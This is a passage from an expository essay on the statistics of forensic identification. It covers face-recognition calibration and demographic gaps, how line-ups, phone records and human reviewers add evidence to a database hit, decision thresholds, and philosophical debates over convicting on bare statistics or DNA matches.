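These averages hide errors for particular groups. When Geradts used one calibration for everyone, the ratios for camera and video images were too high for South and Southeast Asian and Afro-Caribbean faces and too low for European ones. Across seven systems, the gap between the most overstated and most understated groups averaged more than fivefold. Real photographs showed the same overall pattern. In one collection of 800 people, the gap ranged from 6-fold to 15-fold depending on the system, but in a set of clearer pictures it was about twofold.

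Adding image quality to the calibration cut one system's Cllr on video from 0.44 to 0.26 but left the gap between groups unchanged. The system that was most accurate on still images had the largest gap on video, so a laboratory cannot assume that an upgrade will make its ratios fairer.

The study's best evidence on real cameras comes from SCface. Geradts calibrated the commercial system on artificial stills, adjusted each score for how strongly the same image resembled 600 artificial strangers, and reached a Cllr of 0.020. Calibrating on SCface gave 0.018. At the longest distance, 4.2 metres, the figures were 0.075 and 0.070. The artificial stills worked almost as well, which is encouraging because laboratories rarely have enough real casework images with known answers. However, Geradts chose this combination after comparing several, and another version of the adjustment gave 4% to 7% of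 different-person pairs a likelihood ratio above 1.

So the method is well supported for indoor cameras a few metres away, at least for the mostly Croatian volunteers in SCface. Support is much weaker for distant, moving or badly lit faces, where the evidence comes largely from simulations. Published results may also leave out the hardest images. With its default settings, the commercial system failed to find a face in 22% of Geradts's images, mostly the small faces in stills and video. A test that drops such images without reporting it will overstate how well the system performs in casework.

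Close look-alikes remain a problem even when the average calibration is good. Between 74% and 84% of the artificial look-alike pairs received a likelihood ratio above 1, and 7% to 9% received one above 100.

### Whose likelihood ratio is it?

Lund and Iyer, two statisticians at NIST, argue that Bayesian decision theory does not support having jurors use an expert's likelihood ratio in place of their own. In that theory, jurors update their own prior odds with their own likelihood ratios. An expert's ratio reflects the expert's judgement about which alternative sources to consider, which data are relevant and which curve to fit.

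Lund and Iyer illustrate this with glass fragments from a broken window and from a suspect. The evidence is how strongly the fragments bend light, and a published set of 2,269 glass samples shows how common each value is. Three textbook estimates from that set, which differ only in how much they smooth the data, give likelihood ratios of 196, 184 and 72. Other estimates that also pass a standard test of fit widen the range. Lund and Iyer want experts to report such ranges under progressively stricter assumptions, an arrangement they call an uncertainty pyramid.

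Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*, called this a straw man. They wrote that nobody recommends that jurors adopt an expert's ratio without question. The expert explains the number, lawyers challenge it, and jurors accept, reject or adapt it. They also denied that a likelihood ratio has a "true value", because it describes a state of knowledge. Calibration and validation studies show whether an expert's numbers are appropriate, and testing how far they depend on assumptions is already normal practice. They feared that the criticism would drive experts back to simply declaring a match, which hides the assumptions altogether. Someone used the criticism in an Australian case 11 days after it appeared.

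Both sides want experts to explore how much their assumptions matter, so they are closer than their tone suggests. Validation answers part of the criticism because it tests a model's output, whatever assumptions went in. But it cannot always show which model is better. In Geradts's study, separate calibrations for each ancestry group changed some ratios by a factor of two or more without improving the overall Cllr. A reviewer who sees only one of those ratios cannot know that another reasonable choice would have halved it, so Lund and Iyer's request for a range is sensible even for a validated system.

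### ISO 21043 and proposed Rule 707

The international standard for forensic science, ISO 21043, now includes likelihood ratios in its requirements. Its part on interpretation, *Forensic sciences* (ISO, 2025), covers both human judgement and statistical models. Laboratories must have documented methods that suit their intended use, and must justify and record any departure from them. The standard recommends validation studies to support these methods but does not require them. In *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences*, Morrison, Elliot and colleagues (2025) favour a stricter approach, in which laboratories calibrate and validate their methods under casework conditions.

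*The Trojan Horse of 'Impossibility'* (Kotsoglou and Biedermann, 2026) quotes the central clause, which requires examiners to assess how probable their observations are under each of two competing propositions and take the ratio. Another clause allows a categorical opinion, such as "this gun fired this bullet", only if the examiner judges that the observations would be impossible under any alternative. Kotsoglou and Biedermann object that examiners can almost never show this, because they have not examined most of the possible sources.

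American federal courts have no special rule for a match report that comes straight from a machine. Proposed Rule 707, whose text appears in *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, would cover machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness. Such evidence would have to meet the reliability requirements for expert testimony if those requirements would apply to the same evidence given by a person. They include sufficient data, reliable methods and reliable application of those methods to the case. The rule would exempt simple scientific instruments.

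The proposal went out for public comment in August 2025. According to Lexvisio (2026), the American Bar Association opposed it as redundant, arguing that the existing rules on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis. In May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) recommended no action for the time being. The committee revised the text, planned further study and scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether courts need the rule at all. The rule is still a draft in late 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that the earliest it could take effect was more than three years away.

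## When a second check adds evidence, and how people review hits

A face score alone rarely identifies one person among millions, so investigators look for a second piece of evidence, such as a witness, a phone record or an examiner's opinion. They can combine it with the first by multiplying likelihood ratios, as long as the second ratio takes the first piece of evidence as known:

combined likelihood ratio = ratio for the first item × ratio for the second item given the first

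After a search hit, the second ratio compares how probable the new evidence is if the man is the culprit with how probable it is if he is an innocent man the search has already picked out. If a detective runs the same software on the same two photographs again, it will give the same score whether or not the man is the culprit, so the second ratio is 1 and the repeat adds no evidence.

### Why a line-up adds little after a face search

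In a photo line-up, a witness sees the suspect's picture among pictures of fillers, people the police know to be innocent. Suppose there are five fillers. Witnesses pick the culprit half the time when he is in the line-up, and they pick somebody half the time when he is not. An innocent suspect who looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do will get a sixth of those wrong picks, or 8.3% of line-ups. The likelihood ratio when a witness picks the suspect is therefore 0.50/0.083, or 6.

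That figure applies to a suspect police found through a tip or a fingerprint. *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives the example of Brandon Mayfield, whose fingerprint resembled Ouhnane Daoud's. That resemblance gave no reason to expect their faces to be alike. A face search, however, picks people because they look like the culprit. If an innocent person found this way gets 80% of the wrong picks, witnesses choose him 40% of the time, and the ratio falls to 1.25.

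In the earlier example, with 50% coverage and one expected false hit, a single hit has a 45% chance of being right. A reviewer who treats the witness as independent will raise that chance to 83%, but the correct ratio raises it only to 51%. A witness who fails to pick the suspect also adds little evidence, because the ratio is then 0.50/0.60, or 0.83.

The 80% is an assumption, but experiments support the direction of the effect. In the experiment by Argueta and colleagues, volunteers made more wrong identifications when the look-alike came from a larger pool. *Unfair Lineups Make Witnesses More Likely to Confuse Innocent and Guilty Suspects*, an experiment with 8,925 people, found that when a suspect stood out, witnesses were more willing to pick that suspect and worse at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones. Much of the older line-up research may understate the problem. *Lineup fairness*,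 for example, used line-ups designed on the assumption that "police would never apprehend a suspect because he matches a perpetrator".

Police could draw the fillers from the same candidate list, so that everyone in the line-up resembles the culprit. This would protect an innocent suspect better but make a guilty one harder to recognise, and Detroit's police rules forbid it. Software may also choose fillers who look less alike to people than to the software. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, found that human and software similarity ratings correlated at only about 0.5, and warned that software-chosen fillers could make line-ups unfair.

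Some follow-up checks are weaker still. Clare Garvie, writing for the American association of criminal defence lawyers (NACDL), describes detectives who showed a photo line-up to someone who had seen only the video of the crime, and who was therefore comparing much the same pictures as the software had. In another case, New York detectives texted a witness the software's "possible match" and asked whether this was the man who had often come into the store. Such a question makes a "yes" more likely whether or not the man is guilty.

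The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), filed in support of a woman suing over her arrest, quotes the American Law Institute's advice that police should have "a substantial basis" for suspecting someone before showing him to a witness. Detroit now requires independent evidence beyond a face search before a line-up. The *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024) in another wrongful-arrest case bars the city from weakening this rule for four years. Fitzgerald reports that a working group of face examiners has drafted guidance advising police not to rely on eyewitnesses alone to corroborate a hit.

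A court can adjust for the dependence only if it knows about the search. Rouse's *Witness-Washing Facial Recognition Technology* describes cases where prosecutors disclose the witness's choice but not the software that picked out the suspect. A juror would then apply something like the ratio of 6 when the right one is closer to 1.

### Evidence that does not depend on the face

A phone's location has nothing to do with its owner's face, so it can add much more evidence. Suppose the culprit's phone has an 80% chance of showing up near the shop at the time of the crime (he might have left it at home), and the phone of an innocent look-alike from elsewhere in the city has a 1 in 500 chance. Finding a suspect's phone there then has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.002, or 400.

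That ratio would be far too high for a man who works next door. If his phone is near the shop one afternoon in five anyway, the ratio is only 4. Every case in the table starts from the same 45% hit.

| Second check | If he is the culprit | If he is innocent | Likelihood ratio | Chance that he is the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witness picks him | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 51% |
| Phone was near the shop, and he has no link to the area | 80% | 0.2% | 400 | 99.7% |
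| Phone was near the shop, and he works next door | 80% | 20% | 4 | 77% |
| Phone was not near the shop, and he has no link to the area | 20% | 99.8% | 0.2 | 14% |

Travel and payment records work the same way. Their value depends on how surprising they would be for this particular man if he were innocent, and a reviewer needs to know something about his ordinary routine to judge that.

### Suspicious details in an innocent life

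The ratio of 400 also assumes that investigators decided beforehand to check one place and one time. If they look through months of a man's life for anything odd, they will usually find something.

Suppose they check 50 things about him, such as purchases, debts, journeys and contacts, and each has a 3% chance of looking suspicious if he is innocent. If the checks are independent, 78% of innocent people will have at least one suspicious detail, and 19% will have three or more. A report that mentioned only three suspicious details might give the chance of such a coincidence as 0.03³, or 1 in 37,000. That would be right for three details named in advance, but here the investigators could have picked any three out of 50.

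The 47 checks that found nothing also count. Suppose each detail appears in 6% of guilty people and 3% of innocent people. Three suspicious details then have a combined ratio of 2 × 2 × 2, or 8. Each check that finds nothing has a ratio of 0.94/0.97, which is only slightly below 1, but 47 of them multiply to 0.23. All 50 checks together have a ratio of about 1.8, which raises a 45% hit to 60%. A reviewer who saw only the three suspicious details would have raised it to 87%.

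Mayfield's religion and his work for a convicted terrorist are details of this kind, since both are true of some innocent lawyers. How much weight they deserved depended partly on how many other facts the FBI's agents would have found equally suspicious.

Investigators can guard against this by listing their checks before they start and reporting all the results. Better still, they can measure how often the same effort finds something suspicious about people who are probably innocent. An insurer could mix randomly chosen claims with the flagged ones and have staff investigate them all without knowing which are which. Police would find it harder to justify searching the private lives of random people, but they could make the same comparison with records they already hold.

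### Looking for evidence against the hit

In the phone example, before anyone looks, there is a 36% chance that the phone was near the shop, which would raise the probability of guilt to 99.7%, and a 64% chance that it was not, which would lower it to 14%. The average of the two results, weighted by how likely each is, is the original 45%. The same is true of any check, so an investigation can be expected to raise the probability only if someone has left out the results that would lower it.

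So investigators should look for the evidence that would most clearly rule the man out. Suppose a border record puts him abroad on the day of the crime. If he is the culprit, the chance of such a record might be 1 in 10,000, since it would take a clerical error or someone else using his passport. If he is innocent, the chance might be 1 in 100. The ratio is 0.01, which lowers the probability that he is the culprit from 45% to 0.8%.

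Evidence against a hit is also of little use if reviewers can always explain it away. In Mayfield's case, the examiners said that the part of the print that did not fit came from a separate touch. If they would have explained away any mismatch, then finding no unexplained mismatch was very weak evidence that the print was his. The same problem can arise with simpler evidence. Rouse recounts that Detroit police arrested a woman who was eight months pregnant for a carjacking, although the victim had indicated that the carjacker was not pregnant.

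### How well people choose from a candidate list

The person who checks a list of candidates is often the first safeguard against a wrong hit. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on lists like those Australian passport officers review. For each applicant, the software searched more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight closest. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced one of the eight with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant was absent.

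| Group | Number tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who review such lists | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist face examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "absent" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the officers. The officers did better than random guessing among the nine possible answers, which would be right only 11% of the time. But they did no better than untrained people, even though they checked about 60 lists a day. White and colleagues found no link between accuracy and years in the job. Staff members' scores ranged from 20% to 85%, so an agency might gain more by testing its reviewers than by relying on experience.

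The examiners did better mainly because they chose the wrong person less often. They were about as likely as the others to say "absent" when the applicant was there. Only seven examiners took part, so the 69% is a rough figure, and the time limit may have hurt a group that normally compares faces slowly. The test also had far more true matches than ordinary passport work. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one application in 400 is fraudulent, and they suggest that accuracy could be worse when true matches are so rare.

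### How a computer's answer sways people

In White's experiments, the software chose the faces but did not indicate which one was the match. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, studied how seeing an answer first affects people's judgments. They showed 376 volunteers 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some volunteers saw each pair with a label, "same person" or "different people", said to come from a computer or another human. Each pair had one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the other half, so the labels gave no information about the right answer.

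| Label shown | Said "same" when the faces were the same | Said "same" when they were different |
|---|---|---|
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| None | 70% | 19% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

The labels changed how much resemblance people wanted before saying "same", but did not make them measurably worse at telling faces apart. More volunteers said they distrusted identifications made by other people than by computers, but both kinds of label influenced them equally.

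The first row always applies to someone reviewing a search hit, because the software has already suggested a match. From these figures, a "same" from such a reviewer has a likelihood ratio of 0.72/0.25, or 2.9, compared with 3.7 from a reviewer who saw no label. The difference is modest and uncertain. An agency should worry more that even the judgements made without a label were weak evidence, at least from untrained people looking at hard pairs.

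People rely on the computer most when the comparison is hard. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that the algorithm's labels influenced people more when the faces were masked. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked them to judge whether they matched. The participants then saw a simulated system's verdict and answered again. They changed their answers more often after two seconds than after ten.

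The system was right on 92.3% of pairs, and participants knew this. Its help raised their accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, still below the 92.3% they would have reached by copying it every time. But their accuracy fell on the pairs it got wrong. People who had called their first answer a guess switched to the system's wrong answer 33% of the time, compared with 7% for those who had been definite. The system made only six errors, so these last figures depend on a few pairs.

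The software's 92.3% accurate verdict was worth following in this experiment because half of the pairs were true matches. In a search of a million records, the same error rate would return about 77,000 wrong faces, so the experiment does not show that reviewers should defer to software.

Information about a candidate's past can be at least as misleading as a score. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 people to compare a culprit's picture with three candidates, all presumably innocent. In one task, the candidates had randomly assigned "confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. People rated the candidate with the highest score as the most similar to the culprit, but their choices of culprit split almost evenly among the three. In the other task, one randomly selected candidate had supposedly committed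 similar crimes, and he received 51% of the choices, compared with the third he would have received in an even split.

The participants were online volunteers, not examiners, and most did badly on an attention check. The first task used only white faces and the second only black ones, so the experiment cannot show that a criminal record misleads people more than a score does. But many real systems display arrest records beside the photographs. A record may be a fair reason to raise a man's prior odds. If it also makes his face look more familiar to the examiner, a detective who combines the record with the examiner's opinion will count the record twice.

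### Which safeguards work

In a blind review, a second examiner compares the trace with the candidate without knowing what the first one decided. Howard found that even random labels changed people's answers, which is why the blinding matters. In the large fingerprint study by Hicklin and colleagues, no two examiners made the same false identification, so a blind second opinion would probably have caught most of those errors.

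A second examiner helps much less with close look-alikes than with careless mistakes, because both examiners see the same misleading pair. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 wrong hits are look-alikes that fool half of all examiners, and that each of the rest fools 1 examiner in 1,000. The first examiner will wrongly accept about 110 hits, 100 of them look-alikes. A blind second examiner will accept about 50 of those 110. If examiners recognise 90% of true matches, the first opinion has a likelihood ratio of about 82, but the second has a ratio of only about 2. Checking for a deceptive resemblance therefore requires another kind of evidence.

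An agency can also hide scores and shuffle the candidates so that their order doesn't reveal how the search ranked them. Stewart and Kukucka describe an earlier experiment in which researchers secretly shuffled fingerprint search results before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print came first and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was.

Mueller and colleagues' experiments are a reason not to hide scores permanently. Londoners judged 160 pairs of faces, first on their own and then with the output of a real system. In 10% of the pairs, the faces belonged to different people. One group saw a similarity score, and the other saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups improved by about the same amount. But those who saw only the verdict became more inclined to say "match", and their confidence rose as much on borderline pairs as on clear ones. Those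 who saw the score changed their minds less when it was close to the threshold.

The two findings are compatible if examiners compare the faces and record a conclusion before they see the score, then note any change. Stewart and Kukucka recommend a procedure of this kind, called linear sequential unmasking. They would never show examiners irrelevant details, such as a candidate's criminal record.

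Recording an early judgement does not remove the bias. Participants in Hua's experiment gave their own answers first and still followed the system when it was wrong. But the first answer stays on file, and a colleague can combine it with the software's score without counting the software twice. Fingerprint examiners can go further and mark the features of the trace before they see any candidate. The examiner in Mayfield's case had done this, which let the inquiry detect his later changes.

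Agencies can also add people they know are innocent to the candidate list, such as lookalikes who died before the crime. In an ordinary candidate list, nobody can tell when an examiner has picked an innocent person. Stewart and Kukucka want to use known-innocent faces to expose these errors, and White and colleagues suggest inserting known matches to see how many the reviewers miss. An agency needs both kinds of added face to calculate a likelihood ratio for its own staff. That ratio would apply to real hits only if the added faces were as hard to rule out as those the search finds. Neither experiment tested how well the method works in police casework.

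### Showing the odds as whole numbers

Even a reviewer who compares faces well can make mistakes when combining that comparison with the base rate. In 1995, psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave 60 students problems such as finding the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer. The students reasoned correctly 16% of the time when the information came as percentages and 46% of the time when it came as counts of people. A 2017 meta-analysis of 35 articles by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found a smaller but still large benefit, with an average of about 4% of answers right with percentages and 24% with counts.

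For a search with a 45% chance that a single hit is right, a screen could show the reviewer that 450 of every 1,000 such hits are right and 550 are wrong. With the error rates from Hicklin's fingerprint study, an examiner would say "same source" for about 282 of the right hits and one of the wrong ones. The screen should also show that about 282 of those 283 identifications would be correct, because about three quarters of answers in the meta-analysis were wrong even when the problems used counts.

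## Whether a hit alone can justify action

Whether a hit alone can justify an action depends on how likely the hit is to be right, how much harm a mistake would do, and how much harm would come from doing nothing. A 45% chance that a hit is right is enough to justify spending ten minutes reading a file, but far from enough to justify sending someone to prison.

### A threshold for each action

Let p be the probability that the hit is right, A the harm of acting against the wrong person, and B the harm of failing to act against the right one. Acting has an expected harm of (1−p) × A, and holding back has an expected harm of p × B. Acting is the better choice when (1−p) × A is the smaller of the two, which gives:

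act if p > A / (A + B)

The odds that the hit is right must be greater than A/B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* traces the use of this kind of reasoning for legal standards of proof to Kaplan (1968).

Suppose a bank searches its customers' photographs for a man who used a forged passport to withdraw someone else's savings. The search returns one hit, with a 45% chance of being right. The harms below are invented.

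| Action | Harm if he is innocent | Harm of holding back if he is the thief | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check his records | $50 | $4,950 | 1% |
| Freeze his account for a day | $200 | $2,000 | 9% |
| Freeze his account for a month | $6,000 | $2,000 | 75% |
| Have him arrested | $95,000 | $5,000 | 95% |

The records check costs $50 in staff time whether or not he is the thief, so if it would prevent a $5,000 loss, skipping it costs $4,950. Losing access to an account for a day is a nuisance, but after a month the person may miss rent. Arrest has a high threshold partly because waiting does little harm while the police can keep investigating. If he were about to board a flight and waiting would cost $50,000, the threshold would drop to about 66%.

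The hit therefore justifies the check and the one-day freeze, but not the long freeze or the arrest. People will disagree about the harms, since nobody can measure exactly how bad a night in a cell is. But the decision depends only on the ratio of the harms, and to justify an arrest at 45%, someone would have to believe that arresting an innocent man does less harm than leaving a guilty one free a while longer.

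The formula compares acting with doing nothing, but it is usually also possible to find out more first. A hit with a 96% chance of being right passes the threshold for arrest. But if a check then showed that the suspect's phone was nowhere near the crime, the ratio of 0.2 from the earlier phone example would lower that chance to 83%, which is below the threshold. When a quick check could change the decision, it should come before the arrest.

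### When 99% seems too little

On this view, a criminal court should convict when the probability of guilt exceeds a very high threshold. If convicting an innocent person is 99 times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, that threshold is 99%. Several thought experiments, which philosophers call the proof paradox, suggest that a high probability is not enough.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen published the gatecrasher case in 1977:

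1. A thousand people watched a rodeo, but only 499 paid, so 501 got in without paying.
2. The organisers issued no tickets, and no witness can say who paid.
3. They sue one spectator, and the court knows nothing else about him.
4. The probability that he did not pay is therefore 50.1%.
5. A civil court should find against a defendant when the claim is more likely true than false.

It follows that he should lose. But the same argument works against every other spectator, so the organisers could collect a thousand entrance fees, 499 of them from people who had already paid.

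Charles Nesson's prisoner case, from 1979, applies the criminal standard:

1. A hundred prisoners are exercising in a yard when 99 of them attack and kill a guard. The other one takes no part.
2. No evidence shows which prisoner that was.
3. Prosecutors charge one of the hundred, and the probability that he is guilty is 99%.
4. A probability of 99% is enough to remove reasonable doubt.

The jury should then convict him, but most people think it should not. Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because it would arise again if the yard held 10,000 prisoners.

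General caution about uncertain evidence cannot explain this reaction, because courts accept other evidence that is no more reliable. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, compare two lawsuits over a bus accident. In one, a witness who is right 70% of the time says the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the local buses. The chance of a mistake is meant to be the same in both, though strictly this requires that the company own half the buses in the witness's town. Courts readily find against the company in the first lawsuit but usually not in the second.

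The example comes from a real case. In 1941, a bus forced a Massachusetts driver into a parked car on a street where only one company ran a regular line. The state's highest court held that "mathematical chances" in the driver's favour were not enough to make the company liable.

### What bare statistics may lack

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that evidence against someone must have the right causal connection to what that person did. When all goes well, the witness says "blue" because a blue bus hit the car. The company's market share has no such connection to the accident.

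In *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, the philosopher Martin Smith objects that some acceptable evidence fails this test. If a witness imagined the blue bus or lied to hurt the company, the accident did not cause her testimony, but a court with no reason to doubt her can still properly rely on it. Other evidence seems to pass the test too easily. A deprived childhood may help cause crime, but courts do not accept it as proof of guilt. Enoch and Fisher (2013) answer in *Statistical Evidence* that good evidence is an effect of the crime, not a cause of it.

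Enoch and colleagues base their own account on sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would probably not have held it had it been false. They compare two lottery ticket owners. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of winning and hasn't seen the result. The second had a better chance but has read the winning numbers in a newspaper, and the chance that the paper is wrong and the ticket won is also one in a million. Most people say that only the second owner knows the ticket lost. Had that ticket won, the newspaper would probably have reported it, whereas the first owner would believe the ticket had lost even if it had won. Similarly, if the accused prisoner had been the one who stood aside, the jury would have heard the same statistics and still convicted him.

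They do not think that courts should seek knowledge for its own sake. They ask readers whether they would rather have their children live under a legal system that convicts only on evidence philosophers would approve of, or one that convicts fewer innocent people. Choosing the first seems to them a kind of fetishism. Their practical objection to bare statistics is about incentives, and it extends Chris Sanchirico's argument about evidence of bad character. If a court will fine every spectator $200 because most did not pay, buying a $20 ticket does not protect anyone from the fine, and an honest person loses another $20.

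Smith replies that sensitivity depends on facts the court does not have. Suppose that 100 people carry televisions out of a shop during a riot, and only one of them has paid. Police stop Joe with a television. If he stole it on impulse, he would otherwise have walked home without one, and there would be no case against him. The evidence is therefore sensitive if Joe stole on impulse, even though it is still only a 99% statistic, but it is not sensitive if he paid. A jury would need to know whether he was guilty before it could apply the test.

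Smith instead asks what would need explaining if the verdict were wrong. If the witness was wrong about the bus, there must be a reason, such as bad light, a lie or a misleading logo. If the accused prisoner is innocent, there is nothing to explain, because one of the hundred had to be innocent. Smith calls the support that the witness provides "normic" and proposes that courts require it as well as a high probability. Enoch and colleagues see some merit in this, but complain that it is hard to say what "calls for explanation" means.

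According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Moss's theory, from a 2018 book, holds that a belief that someone is very probably guilty can amount to knowledge, and that a criminal conviction requires at least that knowledge. Moss holds that knowing something involves ruling out the relevant alternatives. In the prison yard, one alternative is that the accused is the man who stood aside, and the jury has heard nothing that rules it out. But it is hard to decide which alternatives are relevant. A witness who recognises a robber has seldom ruled out a look-alike, and if that possibility were always relevant, few eyewitnesses could secure a conviction.

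### The case for relying on statistics

Some defenders of statistical evidence think the reluctance to use it is a bias. Psychologists call this reluctance the Wells effect, after Gary Wells, who measured it in experiments. Eyewitnesses are often wrong, and suggestive questions can change what they remember. Suppose a court accepts witnesses who leave a 10% chance of innocence but rejects statistics that leave a 1% chance. About 100 of every 1,000 convictions based on such witnesses will be wrong, compared with about 10 of every 1,000 based on the statistics. A defendant convicted on eyewitness testimony has good reason to ask why the court preferred it.

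Ross (2021) argues in *Rehabilitating Statistical Evidence* that puzzles about lotteries are a poor guide for courts because individuals can hedge and courts can't. If you found a confidential file in which DNA evidence gave a 999,999 in 1,000,000 chance that your new neighbour was a serial killer, you would not let him babysit, and you would not have to decide whether you "know" that he is guilty. A court must either convict him or let him go. So even if a private person should believe only that he is very probably guilty, it doesn't follow that the court should acquit.

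Ross attributes the discomfort to how visible the risk of error is. Anyone who hears about the hundredth prisoner pictures him on trial. A witness's story carries a similar or greater risk, but jurors can follow it without thinking about the risk.

Ross would still reject some statistics. Even if women committed 99.9% of thefts of game consoles, a court should not convict a woman just because the only other suspect was a man, since repeated use of such figures would oppress a whole group. Ross would also allow an acquittal in the prisoner case. Such cases are rare, so acquitting would do little harm, and convicting could damage public confidence. Stranger rapes in which DNA is the only evidence are much more common, and a rule against convicting in those cases would let many guilty men go free.

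Other defenders accept the verdicts that most people favour, but deny that the probability was ever high enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kaye argued in 1979 that a plaintiff who brings only a statistic has brought suspiciously little, and that the court should lower its estimate accordingly. This is good advice about search hits. If prosecutors present only a hit, a jury should want to know whether the police checked the man's phone and travel records, and what they found. Kaye's argument doesn't solve the prisoner case, which is defined as having no other evidence.

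Ross's point about hedging seems right, and it also matters outside court. A bank or a police force can usually watch an account or ask for documents without treating anyone as guilty, so it has less excuse than a jury for acting drastically on a number. Ross is less convincing on why DNA and the prisoner case should be treated differently. Much of the difference may be that a one-in-a-billion chance of error is far smaller than one in a hundred.

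### Convicting on a DNA database hit alone

Courts have had to decide whether a DNA match is sufficient evidence on its own. Ross describes *Wilson v DPP* (2017), in which the Irish Supreme Court held that it could be. The expert had put the chance of a coincidental match at one in a billion. A Missouri appeals court had reached a similar conclusion in 2008 about a profile with a probability of one in a quintillion (a billion billion), provided that the location, amount and type of DNA did not fit casual contact. But in *R v Lashley* (2000), an English court rejected a DNA case because five or six people in the country might have had the profile. If one of six matching people is guilty and no other evidence distinguishes them, each has only a 17% chance of being the culprit.

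Roth (2010), in *Safety in Numbers?*, argues that an extremely high probability can satisfy the reasonable doubt standard even though it leaves room for error. Because the evidence in these cases is almost entirely numerical, Roth wants courts to set a numerical minimum, and suggests starting at a 99.9% probability that the defendant is the source of the DNA. By the formula above, this threshold implies that convicting the wrong person is 999 times as bad as acquitting the actual source.

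This source probability is a posterior probability, so it depends on how many other people could have left the DNA. Suppose there are 10 million of them, all untested and each as likely as the defendant:

| Random match probability | Odds that he is the source | Source probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1.1 million | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |
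| 1 in 1 quintillion | 100 billion to 1 | over 99.9999% |

A profile like the one in *Wilson* would fall short, because it gives only 99.8% even with 2 million possible sources, a more plausible number for Ireland. The partial profile in John Puckett's trial, in the top row, falls much further short.

The bottom row covers only coincidental matches, not laboratory error, so it makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Testing a fresh sample from him would catch a mislabelled database record, though not a contaminated crime stain. To be 99.9% sure that he is the source, out of 10 million possible sources, we would need the total risk of a false match to him to be below about 1 in 10 billion, and no laboratory can run enough test comparisons to show that. Ordinary facts such as his age, sex and address help more than an even smaller chance of coincidence. If they place him among 10,000 possible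 sources, a total risk of 1 in 10 million is enough.

Enoch and Fisher think that a DNA hit passes the sensitivity test because, if the defendant had not committed the crime, the stain would have contained someone else's DNA and he would not have matched. A large search does not change this, because it does not make a coincidental match more likely for this particular man. An imaginary test called DNA*, which works like DNA but leaves only a 70% probability of guilt, poses a problem for their view. They admit that people would be as reluctant to convict on DNA* as on other statistics. Yet DNA* seems sensitive too, since an innocent man would probably not have matched. Sensitivity alone therefore cannot explain why people trust real DNA, and Enoch and Fisher attribute that trust partly to the very high probability of guilt it gives.

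Smith's standard would block the conviction, because an innocent person can match by chance and a chance match needs no special explanation. Smith leaves open whether this counts against the convictions or against the standard. Enoch and Fisher disagree that a chance match needs no special explanation, and say that people would look for a deeper one if a man convicted on DNA proved to be innocent. Each view seems right for a different kind of search. People wouldn't wonder why a false hit turned up in a search expected to produce ten of them, but they would suspect a swapped sample or an unknown twin after a false match on a one-in-a-quintillion profile. But if the need for an explanation grows as a coincidence becomes less likely, Smith's standard is less separate from probability than it was meant to be.

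Thomson's test gives a jury little help here, because the jury would have to decide the case before applying it. If the defendant left the stain, that caused the match, and if he did not, the match is a coincidence or a mistake. Moss's approach fits one real decision well. In *R v Watters* (2000), an English appeal court overturned a conviction because the DNA evidence had not ruled out the defendant's brother, a possibility that the defence had raised. Testing the brother could have settled that. But only a small probability can rule out an unknown stranger. If a small enough probability can do that, Moss must explain why it could not also rule out innocence in a prison yard with a billion prisoners.

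### Is a DNA hit a bare statistic?

Ross says that a match is statistical evidence because it incriminates the defendant through an estimate of how rare his profile is. Smith is inclined to agree but points out that a number alone does not make evidence statistical, since an expert could attach an error rate to a witness's testimony without making it statistical.

Bayes's rule in odds form shows how much of a probability comes from the prior odds and how much from the evidence, which the final probability alone does not. In the prison yard, the 99 to 1 are prior odds, and nobody has observed anything that separates the accused from the others. A man with a one-in-a-billion profile and 10 million other candidates starts at 1 to 10 million, and the match multiplies his odds by a billion. Both men end up at about 99%, but only the second got there because of a test on him, which he can challenge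 by asking another laboratory to repeat it.

Some scholars have therefore proposed judging evidence by its likelihood ratio, because they hold that bare statistics have a ratio of 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christian Dahlman says the ratio is well above 1 under plausible assumptions. Puckett's case shows that a high ratio is not enough on its own. A court also needs a high posterior probability, and it is reasonable to ask that much of it come from evidence about the defendant himself.

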